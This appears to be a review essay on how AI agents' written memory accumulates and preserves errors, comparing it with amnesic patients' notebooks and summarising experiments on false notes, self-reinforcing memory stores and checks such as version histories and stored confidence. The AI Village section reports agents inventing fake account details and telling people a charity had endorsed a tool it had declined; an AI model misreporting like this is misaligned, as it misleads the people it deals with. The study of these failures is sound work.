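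Learning to use a memory aid also takes a kind of memory. Glisky, Schacter and Tulving taught four patients words they might need for using a computer as a memory aid (*Learning and Retention of Computer-Related Vocabulary in Memory-Impaired Patients*, 1986). They showed each definition with part of the word and removed letters as the patients improved. All four learned the words, but slowly, and they depended heavily on seeing the first letter. Gopi and colleagues add that changing the wording of a definition caused the patients much more trouble than it caused people without memory impairments. A patient might produce "loop" for "a repeated portion of a program" but not for another description of the same thing.

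Errorless teaching may help with this step. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, a review of research on a form of amnesia usually linked to heavy drinking and vitamin deficiency, describes a patient who learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid and did better with errorless teaching than with trial and error. But a person who knows how to use the aid can still enter false information.

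The most basic problem is that people have to know they need the notebook and remember to look at it. Sacks knew another man with profound amnesia who, within minutes, confidently took him for a customer in his delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor, and who thought nothing was wrong. Such a person has no reason to open a notebook. Pagers and phones partly solve this by sounding a reminder, and Gopi and colleagues describe studies in which phones improved daily life over a long period, even for people with severe impairments. But these devices require extensive training, and a software update that changes the screen can make them harder to use.

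Most of the results in Gopi and colleagues' review concern whether people use these aids and cope better, not how often the entries are wrong. Suppose someone writes "took the pill" on the way to the bathroom, but the telephone rings and they never take it. An hour later, they don't remember the interruption, so they can't tell this entry from a true one. A relative who counts the pills could correct it. When Wearing looked at a picture of Venice and said he had never been there, Deborah knew that they had been several times.

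One aid in the review could correct some errors without another person. Boman and colleagues fitted homes with sensors that registered whether someone had completed an activity, and the system reminded them if they hadn't. Four of the five participants found it helpful. The sensors provide a second trace, because they don't depend on what the person wrote or remembers.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took a more favourable view of notebooks in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in his notebook and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was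 on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

They don't think every written record counts as memory in this way. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

- He uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

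Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the fourth condition was necessary, since people may also acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. But it is the most important of the four for detecting errors, and Otto can't check whether it is met. If a neighbour changes "53rd" to "35th" in the notebook, Otto will accept the new address even though he never accepted it before, because he accepts everything written there.

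In *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and the Extended Mind* (2004), Kim Sterelny argued that people keep external records in a space they share with others, some of whom may want to deceive them. People therefore have reason to be on guard when they use such records, as they are with much of what they see and hear. They don't need to guard their memories in the same way, because nobody else can rewrite them directly. Otto is easy to exploit if he trusts his notebook as Inga trusts her memory, but once he starts checking it, he no longer accepts it automatically and it works less like memory.

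The difference is smaller than this suggests, because other people can alter someone's memory by telling them false things, as happened with the students who read a misleading account of a wallet theft. But Inga may notice that a false address conflicts with what she remembers, whereas someone can change Otto's notes while he is asleep. Otto would also have trouble catching the error if he had misread the address in the first place, since he has nothing to compare it with except the city itself.

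A paper notebook has some protection that a text file lacks. Otto might notice unfamiliar handwriting or a correction in different ink. When Wearing crossed out an entry, he left it legible, so a reader could see that he had changed his mind. Deleting a line from a plain text file leaves no such mark.

### What people with amnesia keep

People with severe amnesia usually have more than their notes. Like Molaison, they can learn skills without remembering the practice, and Wearing learned a few things this way. He couldn't describe the home where he lived, but as the car approached it he unfastened his seat belt and offered to open the gate. He could walk to the dining room unless he stopped to think about the route. When Sacks asked him to play one of Bach's preludes, he said he had never played any of them, but then he began one and remembered it.

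They can also learn from an unpleasant experience they don't recall. In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a pin hidden between his fingers. She soon forgot the pinprick, but when he reached for her hand again, she pulled it away. When he asked why, she could only suggest that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. This is a single anecdote without the controls of a modern experiment. Still, if the woman had found a note in her own writing that the doctor was harmless, her reluctance would have been a good reason to doubt it, even though she couldn't have said what was wrong with the note.

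Most people with amnesia also keep much of what they knew before their illness, including memories of their own lives, so they can reject a note that conflicts with what they remember of their childhood or marriage. Wearing is an exception. He resembles an agent in this respect, since an agent has no earlier life to remember, but an agent's weights hold far more general knowledge than he had left. When Sacks asked him to name all the composers he knew, this former expert on Renaissance music named six.

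The comparison also understates how much an agent can remember within a session. Wearing could lose a thought before he had finished writing it down, whereas an agent writing a note may still have hours of its own actions in its context window. After the reset, however, the agent retains less than Claparède's patient did. If a website tricks an agent on Monday and the agent doesn't write this down, nothing from Monday will make it hesitate on Tuesday.

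## What happens to a false note that the agent itself wrote?

An agent can sometimes find out that a note is false by trying the same thing again. This works only if the note concerns something that still exists, such as how a tool behaves, and doesn't discourage the agent from trying. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one agent disproved its own note by retrying, while two others still had their false notes after 30 hours.

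### Three notes from a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put each of 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 alone on a simulated island for 30 hours with no task. Each agent controlled a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, including 12 cubes and a rock. Every hour, the researchers emptied the agent's context window and reset the island. Only the agent's own files survived, so these were single-trace agents.

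Each agent kept an event log, with instructions to add to it but never rewrite it. Each agent also kept a knowledge file for techniques and facts about the island. At the start of each hour, the agent's prompt contained the whole knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event.

After the 30 hours, each agent had one hour for each of four goals, each time in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen newcomers with blank files did the same. The experienced agents mostly did better. For example, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But the two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower, and two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

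Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had written in its knowledge file that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. The belief was false, since other agents built towers by placing blocks. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of it from both files, then had the edited and unedited versions of the agent each attempt the task five times. The edited version built significantly taller towers. With five attempts each and no ties, their statistical test reaches significance only if the edited version does better in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings between the two sets, so the improvement must have been fairly consistent. *Is this Machine Playing?*, an earlier project page, reports that a false belief about placing blocks reduced the number of towers, rather than their height, by an order of magnitude.

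Deleting a true note can improve an agent's score, so a better score after a deletion doesn't prove that the note was false. Agent 1 had correctly noted that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But when it could use any method, it got more objects up there than it had with the note, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

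Placing sometimes fails, which may be how agent 7 came to its belief. One newcomer's placement failed at a height of 0.375 and worked at 1.0, and another of its blocks landed beside the target. The newcomer tried again with a more exact height and finished the tower. An agent that gave up sooner could easily have recorded, based on real failures, that placing was unreliable.

Agent 12 wrote a note that jumping lifted it by only about 2 centimetres, and labelled the note "verified". Another agent measured a jump of more than 6 metres. One guess is that Agent 12 read its position before its body had left the ground. Agent 12 then wrote that climbing was "a dead end" and that it shouldn't waste time trying. It never stood on a raised platform during the 30 hours or in the later tests, and it was the only one of the 13 agents that never recorded how to jump onto one.

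Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed. It later tried again at a greater height, and the rock stayed. It then used the rock as a step to reach the island's highest point, where it had failed before.

The wording of the notes may explain some of the difference. A single success refutes "the rock can't be placed", but it doesn't refute "placing is unreliable", because an unreliable method sometimes works. Agent 7's note also recommended an alternative, and agent 12's advised against trying. An agent that only throws blocks won't find out that placing works. But agent 9's note conflicted with something the agent was trying to do. These are only three cases, and other differences between the agents could have mattered as much.

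### Impossible numbers

Some agents caught an error because a number in their records couldn't be right. Agent 10 noted that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles without a miss, and built a monument to the feat. It then tried 50 cycles, which its program completed in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It added a correction to its event log and rewrote the recipe in its knowledge file. Then it juggled ten real cycles, which took 30.7 seconds.

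All of this happened within one hour, while the agent's program and its results were still in the context window. Without the longer test, the next session would have started from a note recording ten successful cycles out of ten.

Agent 1 did something similar with notes from earlier sessions. According to the paper's model-written catalogue of episodes, it noticed that the island's clock seemed to run at an implausible speed, measured it at 62 ticks a second, and found 600 recorded in its own notes. It then repeated several other measurements it had marked as verified and corrected one. Its instructions didn't call for an audit at that point, and it could do one only because the clock was still there to measure.

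### Why the event log didn't help

Agents 7 and 12 kept their false beliefs even though they also had an event log. The log might have contained evidence against the beliefs, but the agents' instructions made this unlikely. The agents had to leave lessons, coordinates and move-by-move detail out of the log, so an entry might mention a failed tower without the height at which the agent had tried to place the block. They also had to keep dates and session references out of the knowledge file, so a belief had no pointer to the event behind it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores such pointers, which let an agent check a lesson but don't make it true.

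The event log wasn't an independent record either, since the agent wrote both files from the same context window. An unedited record of its commands and their results would have been a better second trace. The researchers kept one for their own analysis, but they told each agent that it would forget anything outside its own files.

It's hard to say how often agents repair notes like these. *Harness the Memory* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for agents, reports that its benchmarks don't test whether agents can detect and repair their own earlier errors.

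### A store that only grows

On the island, agent 7 ended up with fewer towers because of its false belief. In a system that keeps writing new notes from old ones, a false note can also lead to more false notes, as with the three entries about Monday's form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured the end result of this process.

Their agent has a store of short records, some true and some false. At each step it goes through the same routine:

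1. It retrieves k records at random, each with the same chance of selection.
2. It answers a question on the basis of those records.
3. It adds its answer to the store as a new record.

The store is append-only, so nothing ever leaves it. False records can become a smaller share of the store only if the agent adds enough true ones.

The rule also limits how false the store can become, because a true record that was there at the start stays for good. Chen and colleagues give this limit as (n − 1)/n, or 0.9938. At one point they define n as the number of records retrieved per step, but 0.9938 is 159/160, which fits the size of the whole store. A store that starts with ten records, nine of them false, would give this value after the agent adds 150 more.

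The language model affects the outcome through the copy function, Chen and colleagues' term for the probability γ(φ) that the agent's next record is false when a share φ of the retrieved records is false. They measured this function directly instead of fitting it to the results.

Let f be the false share of the store and G(f) the chance that the next record is false. The false share tends to rise when G(f) is greater than f and to fall when it is smaller. Suppose that false records are still rare and that the agent never invents falsehoods of its own. A sample of k records then contains a false one with a probability of about k × f, and hardly ever contains two. So

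G(f) ≈ k × f × γ(1/k)

which is greater than f when γ(1/k) is greater than 1/k. This is the threshold that Chen and colleagues use. If the agent reads three records at a time and one is false, it has to copy the falsehood less than a third of the time, or false records will multiply faster than true ones dilute them.

### Why runs end at one extreme or the other

Models are more likely to copy a falsehood when they retrieve more copies of it, which pushes the store towards having the falsehood in nearly all of its records or almost none. Suppose an agent reads three records at a time and copies a falsehood 20% of the time when one record contains it, 80% when two do, and always when all three do.

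| False share of the store now | Chance that the next record is false (illustrative) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1% | Falls |
| 50% | 50% | Balanced |
| 90% | 92.9% | Rises |

The false share keeps shrinking if it starts below the halfway point and keeps growing if it starts above it. If the agent copied a single false record 40% of the time instead of 20%, it would be over the threshold of a third. The figure in the first row would then be 12%, so even a store with few errors would get worse.

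The measured runs followed this pattern. Chen and colleagues started 220 runs with a store that was 90% false. Their figures imply that 173 runs ended with more than about half of the store false, 39 with less than a third false, and only eight in between. If the final shares had been spread evenly, about 45 would have fallen in that range. In an earlier set of 15 runs, false records took over in seven, and four of those finished within two records of the ceiling.

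To check that the gap wasn't an artefact of the set-up, the researchers replaced the model with a reader whose answers didn't depend on what was in the store. With this reader, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range. The average result with the model is misleading because only 8.2% of runs ended near it.

Which extreme a run reaches usually depends on its first few steps. This makes sense if the store begins with only about ten records, since a couple of random samples can then change its make-up considerably. Comparing a model's measured copying with the threshold predicted the direction of drift in 39 of 40 runs with artificial facts and in 353 of 360 runs with 36 real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

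Larger models didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues call a store "captured" by falsehood when the run ends at the false extreme. They predicted this would happen in fewer than half of the runs with the most capable models they tested, but it happened in 85%, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Stores that started half false were captured more often than those that started 90% false.

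### What the model already knows

A model's weights hold general knowledge that can contradict a false record, and Chen and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They divided the Wikidata facts into three groups by how well the models already knew them. When every retrieved record was false, the models copied the falsehood 71.1% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41.1% of the time for the most familiar.

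So prior knowledge gave some protection, but even where that knowledge was strongest, the models followed their notes about two times in five. They copied artificial facts even more often. An agent's own past is closer to the artificial facts in this respect, because a model's training contains no information about whether it submitted a form last Monday.

A false store didn't seem to erase the models' ability to answer correctly. With eight attempts at a question, a model's chance of getting at least one right was 38 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues conclude that false records reduce a model's consistency more than its ability to give the right answer. The models are better off than Page and colleagues' patients, but someone still has to pick the right attempt out of the eight.

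### Attempts to keep the store clean

Chen and colleagues tested several remedies, including adding a fixed number of true records from outside. Falsehood captured 47% of the stores in the comparison runs, and 20%, 33% or 40% of those with added records, depending on when the researchers added them. The timings ranked in the same order for all five models and in a larger sample. The researchers conclude that the timing of checks matters more than their number. Since most runs move towards one extreme early on, the best time is presumably soon after the agent starts writing notes.

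A consistency gate, which admitted a new record only if it was consistent with those already stored, made things worse. Earlier researchers had found that this approach reduced errors, but in a store that is mostly false, a true record doesn't fit with the rest. The gate made every model's stores 99.3% false, though some of them would have recovered without it.

The researchers also labeled each record with its source. The labels made no difference unless they were correlated with whether the records were true. If an agent wrote every record in its store, the label "written by the agent" can't help it tell the true ones from the false ones. A label such as "copied from the server's reply" could help, but only if the agent applied it accurately when it wrote the record.

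All of these percentages depend on random retrieval. Real systems usually rank records by similarity to the question, and when Chen and colleagues switched to such a ranking, the capture rate changed by 50 percentage points. They therefore restrict their results to random retrieval and make no claim about how often stores in deployed agents go wrong. The results also depend on the append-only rule. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Yang and colleagues in which new contents replace old ones and the share of errors settles at a steady level. The island agents fell between these two cases, because they could rewrite their knowledge files but rarely deleted anything.

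### Errors that survive rewriting

Some agents keep a single summary as their memory instead of a growing store. After every step, the model writes a new version from the old summary, its last action and what it now observes. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies this design and calls the survival of inherited errors "self-consistency bias". Suppose the old summary wrongly lists a preparatory step as done. If the next observation has no bearing on that step, the model has no reason to change the claim, and copying it forward would be correct if it were true.

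A false claim can persist even after the agent receives observations that contradict it. Choi and colleagues found such cases when they followed individual claims through one run. They distinguish these from errors that return after a correction and errors that drop out of the summary without any correction. One run isn't enough to estimate how often false claims persist in this way.

They also trained models with four additional objectives and compared the results on two sets of simulated tasks. Training a model to predict labels related to reward produced the best task scores. The claim-by-claim analysis covered only a model without the extra training, so it is unknown whether this objective also reduced inherited errors. They point out that a memory that keeps less of the past will contain fewer old errors, but also fewer of the facts the agent needs.

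Rewriting can also introduce an error into a note that was right. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a notebook kept by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, for an imaginary user who prefers a brand called VelvetEssence. The model recorded the brand as the user's preferred "store" for skincare products. When the model was later asked about cosmetics, the only note that mentioned them was about a neighbour who liked a rival brand, and the model gave the rival's name. A later update deleted 86 notes and left five, which mentioned only rival brands, but the model still answered confidently.

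### Errors that survive deletion

An agent that discovers a false rule in its memory can delete it, but the rule may come back. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, and its log then contains actions that fit the rule. When the agent later searches its logs for lessons, it may derive the same rule again, even if the original is gone. Deleting the rule also does not remove other rules the agent has already derived from those logs.

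Agent 7 on the island could have entered such a cycle. If Cloos and colleagues had deleted its belief only from the knowledge file, the event log could still have described many hours of building towers by throwing blocks. An agent might reasonably have concluded from that log that throwing was the way to build towers. The researchers removed every mention of the belief from both files, so their experiment doesn't show whether the belief would have returned if the log had been left intact.

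Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps its logs and the outcome of each task but never stores a rule. For each new task, it either reads relevant logs directly or uses them to write guidance that it discards afterwards. A selection procedure learns from past results which kind of guidance to use. Wang and colleagues compared this design with other memory designs on three sets of simulated tasks, covering household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The table gives the average of the three success rates for each model.

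| Average success on new tasks | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier tasks | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Stored rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Stored logs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Stored logs and stored rules | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Stored logs and temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows best shows the effect of stored rules. Adding the rules to the logs lowered Llama's score by about ten percentage points and Qwen's by more than four, while Gemma, which had the highest scores, gained a little. Anti-Persistence did best on average with all three models, but it also used the selection procedure, so its lead can't be attributed to discarding the rules alone.

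The success rates also don't show that error reproduction caused the damage, since stored rules could hurt in other ways, such as by taking up space or not fitting the new task. Wang and colleagues' more direct evidence is that earlier rules are associated with later ones, which they describe only as consistent with error reproduction. They also acknowledge that their own design doesn't fully break the cycle, because temporary guidance affects what the agent does, its actions go into the log, and the next guidance comes from the log.

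### False notes in the AI Village

These were all simulated tasks, but similar errors have occurred in the AI Village, where the agents deal with real people. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an agent running on OpenAI's o3 that got stuck while creating a Twitter account and made up a placeholder name and password. That is harmless as long as the agent remembers that the details are invented. The staff suspected that o3 would lose track of this as it compressed its memory, so they checked how often each model invented data and later forgot that it was fake. o3 did this a lot, and none of the other agents did so habitually. The placeholders were also unusually plausible, which would have made them harder to recognise later.

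The same post describes an agent that had both the truth and a falsehood in its memory. The staff had asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that screened people for benefits. The Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned them down twice, in separate emails to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

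Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity Heifer must have reviewed the tool to decline it. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but it added Sonnet's claim to its memory. Its account of Heifer's response became more exaggerated over the following emails, until it was telling people that the charity had validated the tool and was "deploying globally".

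Opus 4.1's memory file was part of every prompt, so the model had both the rejection and the supposed endorsement in its context each time it wrote an email. The two notes came from different sources and contradicted each other, which is how a second trace is supposed to reveal an error, and the original email could have shown which note was right. The agent doesn't seem to have noticed the conflict. The staff found no stated intention to deceive in its reasoning and suggest that it held two contradictory beliefs at once. They leave open whether such claims count as lies, since the claims also happened to serve the agents' goal.

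## Which checks still work when there is only one record?

Claude Opus 4.1 had two notes about the same charity and could have compared them. Suppose an agent has only one record. It handles customer service for an online shop, and its client, the shop's owner, has to approve every refund. On 3 March a customer reports a broken lamp, and the owner writes in a chat, "What about a refund?" The agent misreads this and notes "the client approved the refund on 3 March". The chat disappears when the session ends, so the note is the only record of the exchange. The agent could ask the owner again, which requires no memory. If it has only its notes, it can still run several checks, but most of them would miss the error.

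### Dates, sums and contradictions

An agent can look for entries that can't all be true. If its file lists the customer's lamp order under 5 March, or a $60 refund for a $40 lamp, at least one entry is wrong. If the note dated the approval "Sunday 3 March 2026", the agent could check a calendar and find that the day was a Tuesday. Such checks catch copying errors and impossible measurements, like the juggling times on the simulated island. They miss the false approval, because an approval on 3 March is as consistent with the order, the price and the calendar as a question on that date.

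Models also overlook many contradictions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. A fresh session of the same model found 37% of the internal inconsistencies, and GPT-5.4 found 53%. (A program scored the reviews by matching keywords and line numbers, so these figures are rough.)

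*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that more capable models' answers contain fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and that other models reject the wrong ones less often. A capable agent's false notes may therefore contain few contradictions to find.

When two entries conflict, the agent still has to work out which one to believe. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users whose preferences had changed. With one memory system, Qwen3-8B, a small model, was given both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but answered only 24% of those correctly. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right 73% of the time with the same system. These memories were about users rather than the agent's own work, but an agent with the entries "refund approved" and "refund awaiting approval" has a similar problem. A rule that rejects any new entry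 that contradicts the old ones would make this worse, as Chen and colleagues' consistency gate did, because it would keep the false approval and reject the correction.

### What the weights can contradict

An agent can also check whether a note is plausible given the general knowledge in its model's weights. This knowledge comes from other people's writing, so it doesn't derive from the note. But when text in a model's context contradicts this knowledge, the model often follows the text.

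In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one version, each question came after a single false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director. In another, the model answered first and then saw the false sentence as a new source. A third version used 100 questions, and its prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the text might contain errors. The table shows how often three of the models gave the false answer.

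| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| After the model had answered, obscure subjects | 95.3% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| After the model had answered, famous subjects | 71.7% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

The instruction made by far the biggest difference, although the other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed the false sentence 51% and 71% of the time. Without any added text, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the false sentence to displace. Their low accuracy doesn't fully explain the result, because when the prompt included Claude's own earlier answer, Claude followed the false sentence 93% of the time even on questions it had got right.

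Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models using only questions that all five could reliably answer. They had a model write convincing documents supporting wrong answers about health, psychology and economics. In multiple-choice tests, which also drew on two older sets of questions, about a third of responses mentioned the conflict between the document and what the model knew. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, models mentioned it nearly every time when the document was very implausible, but about 25% of the time when it was highly plausible. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that models keep to what they know more often when the text they are given is less plausible.

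Responses that mentioned the conflict were also much more likely to keep the right answer. But Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning and left it out of their responses. An agent that does this could doubt a note without recording the doubt, which would then be lost when the context window empties.

The weights provide a second trace of public facts, though an unreliable one, and an instruction to use it can help a lot. The same instruction wouldn't help with the refund, because the weights contain no record of what this owner wrote on 3 March. They can supply only general expectations, such as that shops usually refund broken goods, which make the false note look more plausible. Those expectations may also have caused the agent to misread the message. A plausibility check would catch a note that the owner had approved a $4 million refund, but it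 would probably miss an error that came from the model's own expectations.

### Rereading in a fresh session

An agent might catch errors in its old notes that it missed when writing them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct in text from outside. The average "blind spot", a measure of this difference, was 64.5%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%. A new session reads the note as existing text instead of generating it, which might make an error easier to see.

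Reviewing work in a fresh session has shown a modest benefit. In an earlier experiment with the same 150 planted errors, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which wasn't reliably different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. Second reviews in the original session did worse, at 21.7%.

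A fresh session also has the same weights as the old one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They judged each answer in a fresh context, and the prompt didn't reveal which model had produced it. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, those ratios would mean that it accepted about 70% to 90% of its own.

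Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this either. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each question once and then 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. One standard detector treats variation between answers as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The models tested were older ones from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

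A different model can help, because self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. In Song's later experiment, two fresh reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The comparison also used one of the more favourable combinations of runs, and Song couldn't check the original model's reviews against its raw output.

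All of these reviewers had the question or the whole document in front of them. Someone who rereads the refund note doesn't have the owner's message, so they can reread only the agent's conclusion. Rereading could help if the note included the agent's reasoning. In a new session, the agent might notice that "the client wrote 'What about a refund?', so the refund is approved" doesn't follow.

Asking an agent to reconsider can make its answers worse. When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?", DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on how it stored its memories. They also tried telling the model to use memories only when appropriate. This raised its score by 31.6 points when it had the full dialogue and a memory conflicted with evidence. But in tasks where the memory was useful, the same instruction lowered scores by 13 to 21 points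 with every kind of memory they tested. Most of an agent's notes are probably right, so making it suspicious of all of them can also lower its scores.

### Checksums and earlier versions

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good method almost any change produces a different one. If an agent keeps the code where an intruder can't change it, the agent can tell whether someone has altered its notes. A checksum would have shown that the Waterloo researchers had added words to students' files, even when the students never noticed.

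A checksum would also confirm that the refund note is exactly as the agent wrote it, but that doesn't help. It can't distinguish a good revision from a bad one either, because the agent has to compute a new checksum each time it rewrites its file, and the checksum for a misleading summary is as valid as any other.

A version history, which keeps the earlier texts and their dates, can expose errors made when a note is rewritten. For example, the agent might first have written "client asked about refund, 3 March" and later shortened this to "refund approved, 3 March". The earlier version contradicts the later one and doesn't derive from it, so it serves as a second trace for checking the rewrite. A version history could also have corrected the note that turned a user's favourite brand into a shop. But if the agent originally misread the owner's message, every version records the approval, and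 comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

The dates can still help an agent judge how much to trust an entry. If the approval first appears in a version from 20 March, the agent added it long after the owner's message had left its context, probably relying on other notes. If it first appears in a version from 3 March, the agent could still see the message when it wrote the entry, though that didn't prevent the mistake in this example.

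### "It would be in my notes"

An agent can also draw a conclusion from what its file doesn't contain. If it finds no record of an approval, it may infer that the owner hasn't approved the refund. As when people say "I'd remember that", the strength of the inference depends on m, here the probability that a real approval would be in the notes and that the agent would find it. This requires four things:

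- The agent's instructions require it to record every approval.
- The agent follows them before its context window empties.
- No later rewrite removes the entry.
- The agent's search finds it.

If each of these holds 95% of the time, given the ones before it, m is about 0.81. If there was a 50% chance of approval beforehand, and the notes never contain false approvals, the formula from the wedding photograph gives a 16% chance that the owner approved the refund even though the notes don't show it. Under a looser instruction to write down everything worth remembering, perhaps only half of all approvals would reach the notes and stay there. The chance would then be 33%, which is too high for the agent to tell the customer that the owner hasn't approved the refund.

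People can do little to raise their own m after an event, but an agent's operators can set a stricter rule in advance. They could require the agent to write a line for every open request, marking it "asked", "approved" or "refused". A missing line would then show that the agent had failed to record something, and wouldn't be evidence that nothing had happened.

This kind of inference can also expose a false entry. People who had studied pictures rejected a word when no picture of it came to mind. If an agent has to copy the client's exact words next to every approval, it can likewise doubt an approval that has no quotation. The refund note would fail this check. Having to copy "What about a refund?" might also have made the agent notice its mistake when it wrote the note.

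Models are not very good at noticing omissions unless directed to look for them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that missing steps were the hardest errors for models to detect in a chain of reasoning. The models caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types. A prompt aimed at omissions raised this to 90%, but the models also wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. In Song's later experiment, the reviewers found between 14% and 21% of missing functions. An ordinary program would be a safer way to check whether the line for the client's words is empty.

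### Writing down the doubt

The agent is in the best position to express doubt when it first writes the note, because it can still see the owner's message. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose a system called BeliefMem that stores this doubt. Their example is an agent whose requests to an online service repeatedly time out. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, so the agent stops using it and never discovers that the problem was temporary. BeliefMem stores both explanations with a probability for each, and works as follows:

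1. After an observation, a language model extracts possible conclusions and rates how strongly the observation supports each one, from 0 to 1.
2. If the subject is new, the system stores the conclusions with these ratings as their probabilities, but raises any below 0.7 to 0.7 and lowers any above 0.9 to 0.9.
3. If a later observation supports a stored conclusion with strength s, its probability p rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s), up to a maximum of 0.99.
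4. If a later observation supports a rival conclusion instead, p falls to 0.25. The system keeps the old version and its date.
5. When the agent needs a memory, the system looks for subjects that resemble the current situation, and gives a lower rank to those it hasn't updated recently. It then shows the agent up to four rival conclusions for each subject, with their probabilities.

Suppose the agent stores "approved" at 0.7 and "only asked" at 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and they needn't add up to 1 because the system rates each conclusion separately. The owner later writes, "Is the lamp sorted?", and the model rates this as support of 0.5 for "approved". "Approved" then rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and "only asked" falls to 0.25. If the owner next writes that they are still deciding, and the model rates this as support of 0.8 for "only asked", then "only asked" rises to 0.85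 and "approved" falls to 0.25. One ambiguous message can favour the wrong conclusion, but the agent still has the other conclusion stored, which gives it a reason to ask before it pays.

The formula in step 3 treats each observation as independent evidence. If an agent counted each rereading of its own note as new evidence with a strength of 0.5, five rereadings would raise the confidence score for "approved" from 0.7 to the maximum of 0.99. The minimum in step 2 is also questionable. If the model assigned a conclusion a probability of only 30%, the system would still store it with a score of 0.7. Liao and colleagues describe the numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so conclusions with a score of 0.7 aren't necessarily right 70% of the time.

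The BeliefMem results are for GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that run for up to 35 sessions, and for a Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text world. The LoCoMo score measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| BeliefMem without showing the probabilities | 28.5 | 51.8% |
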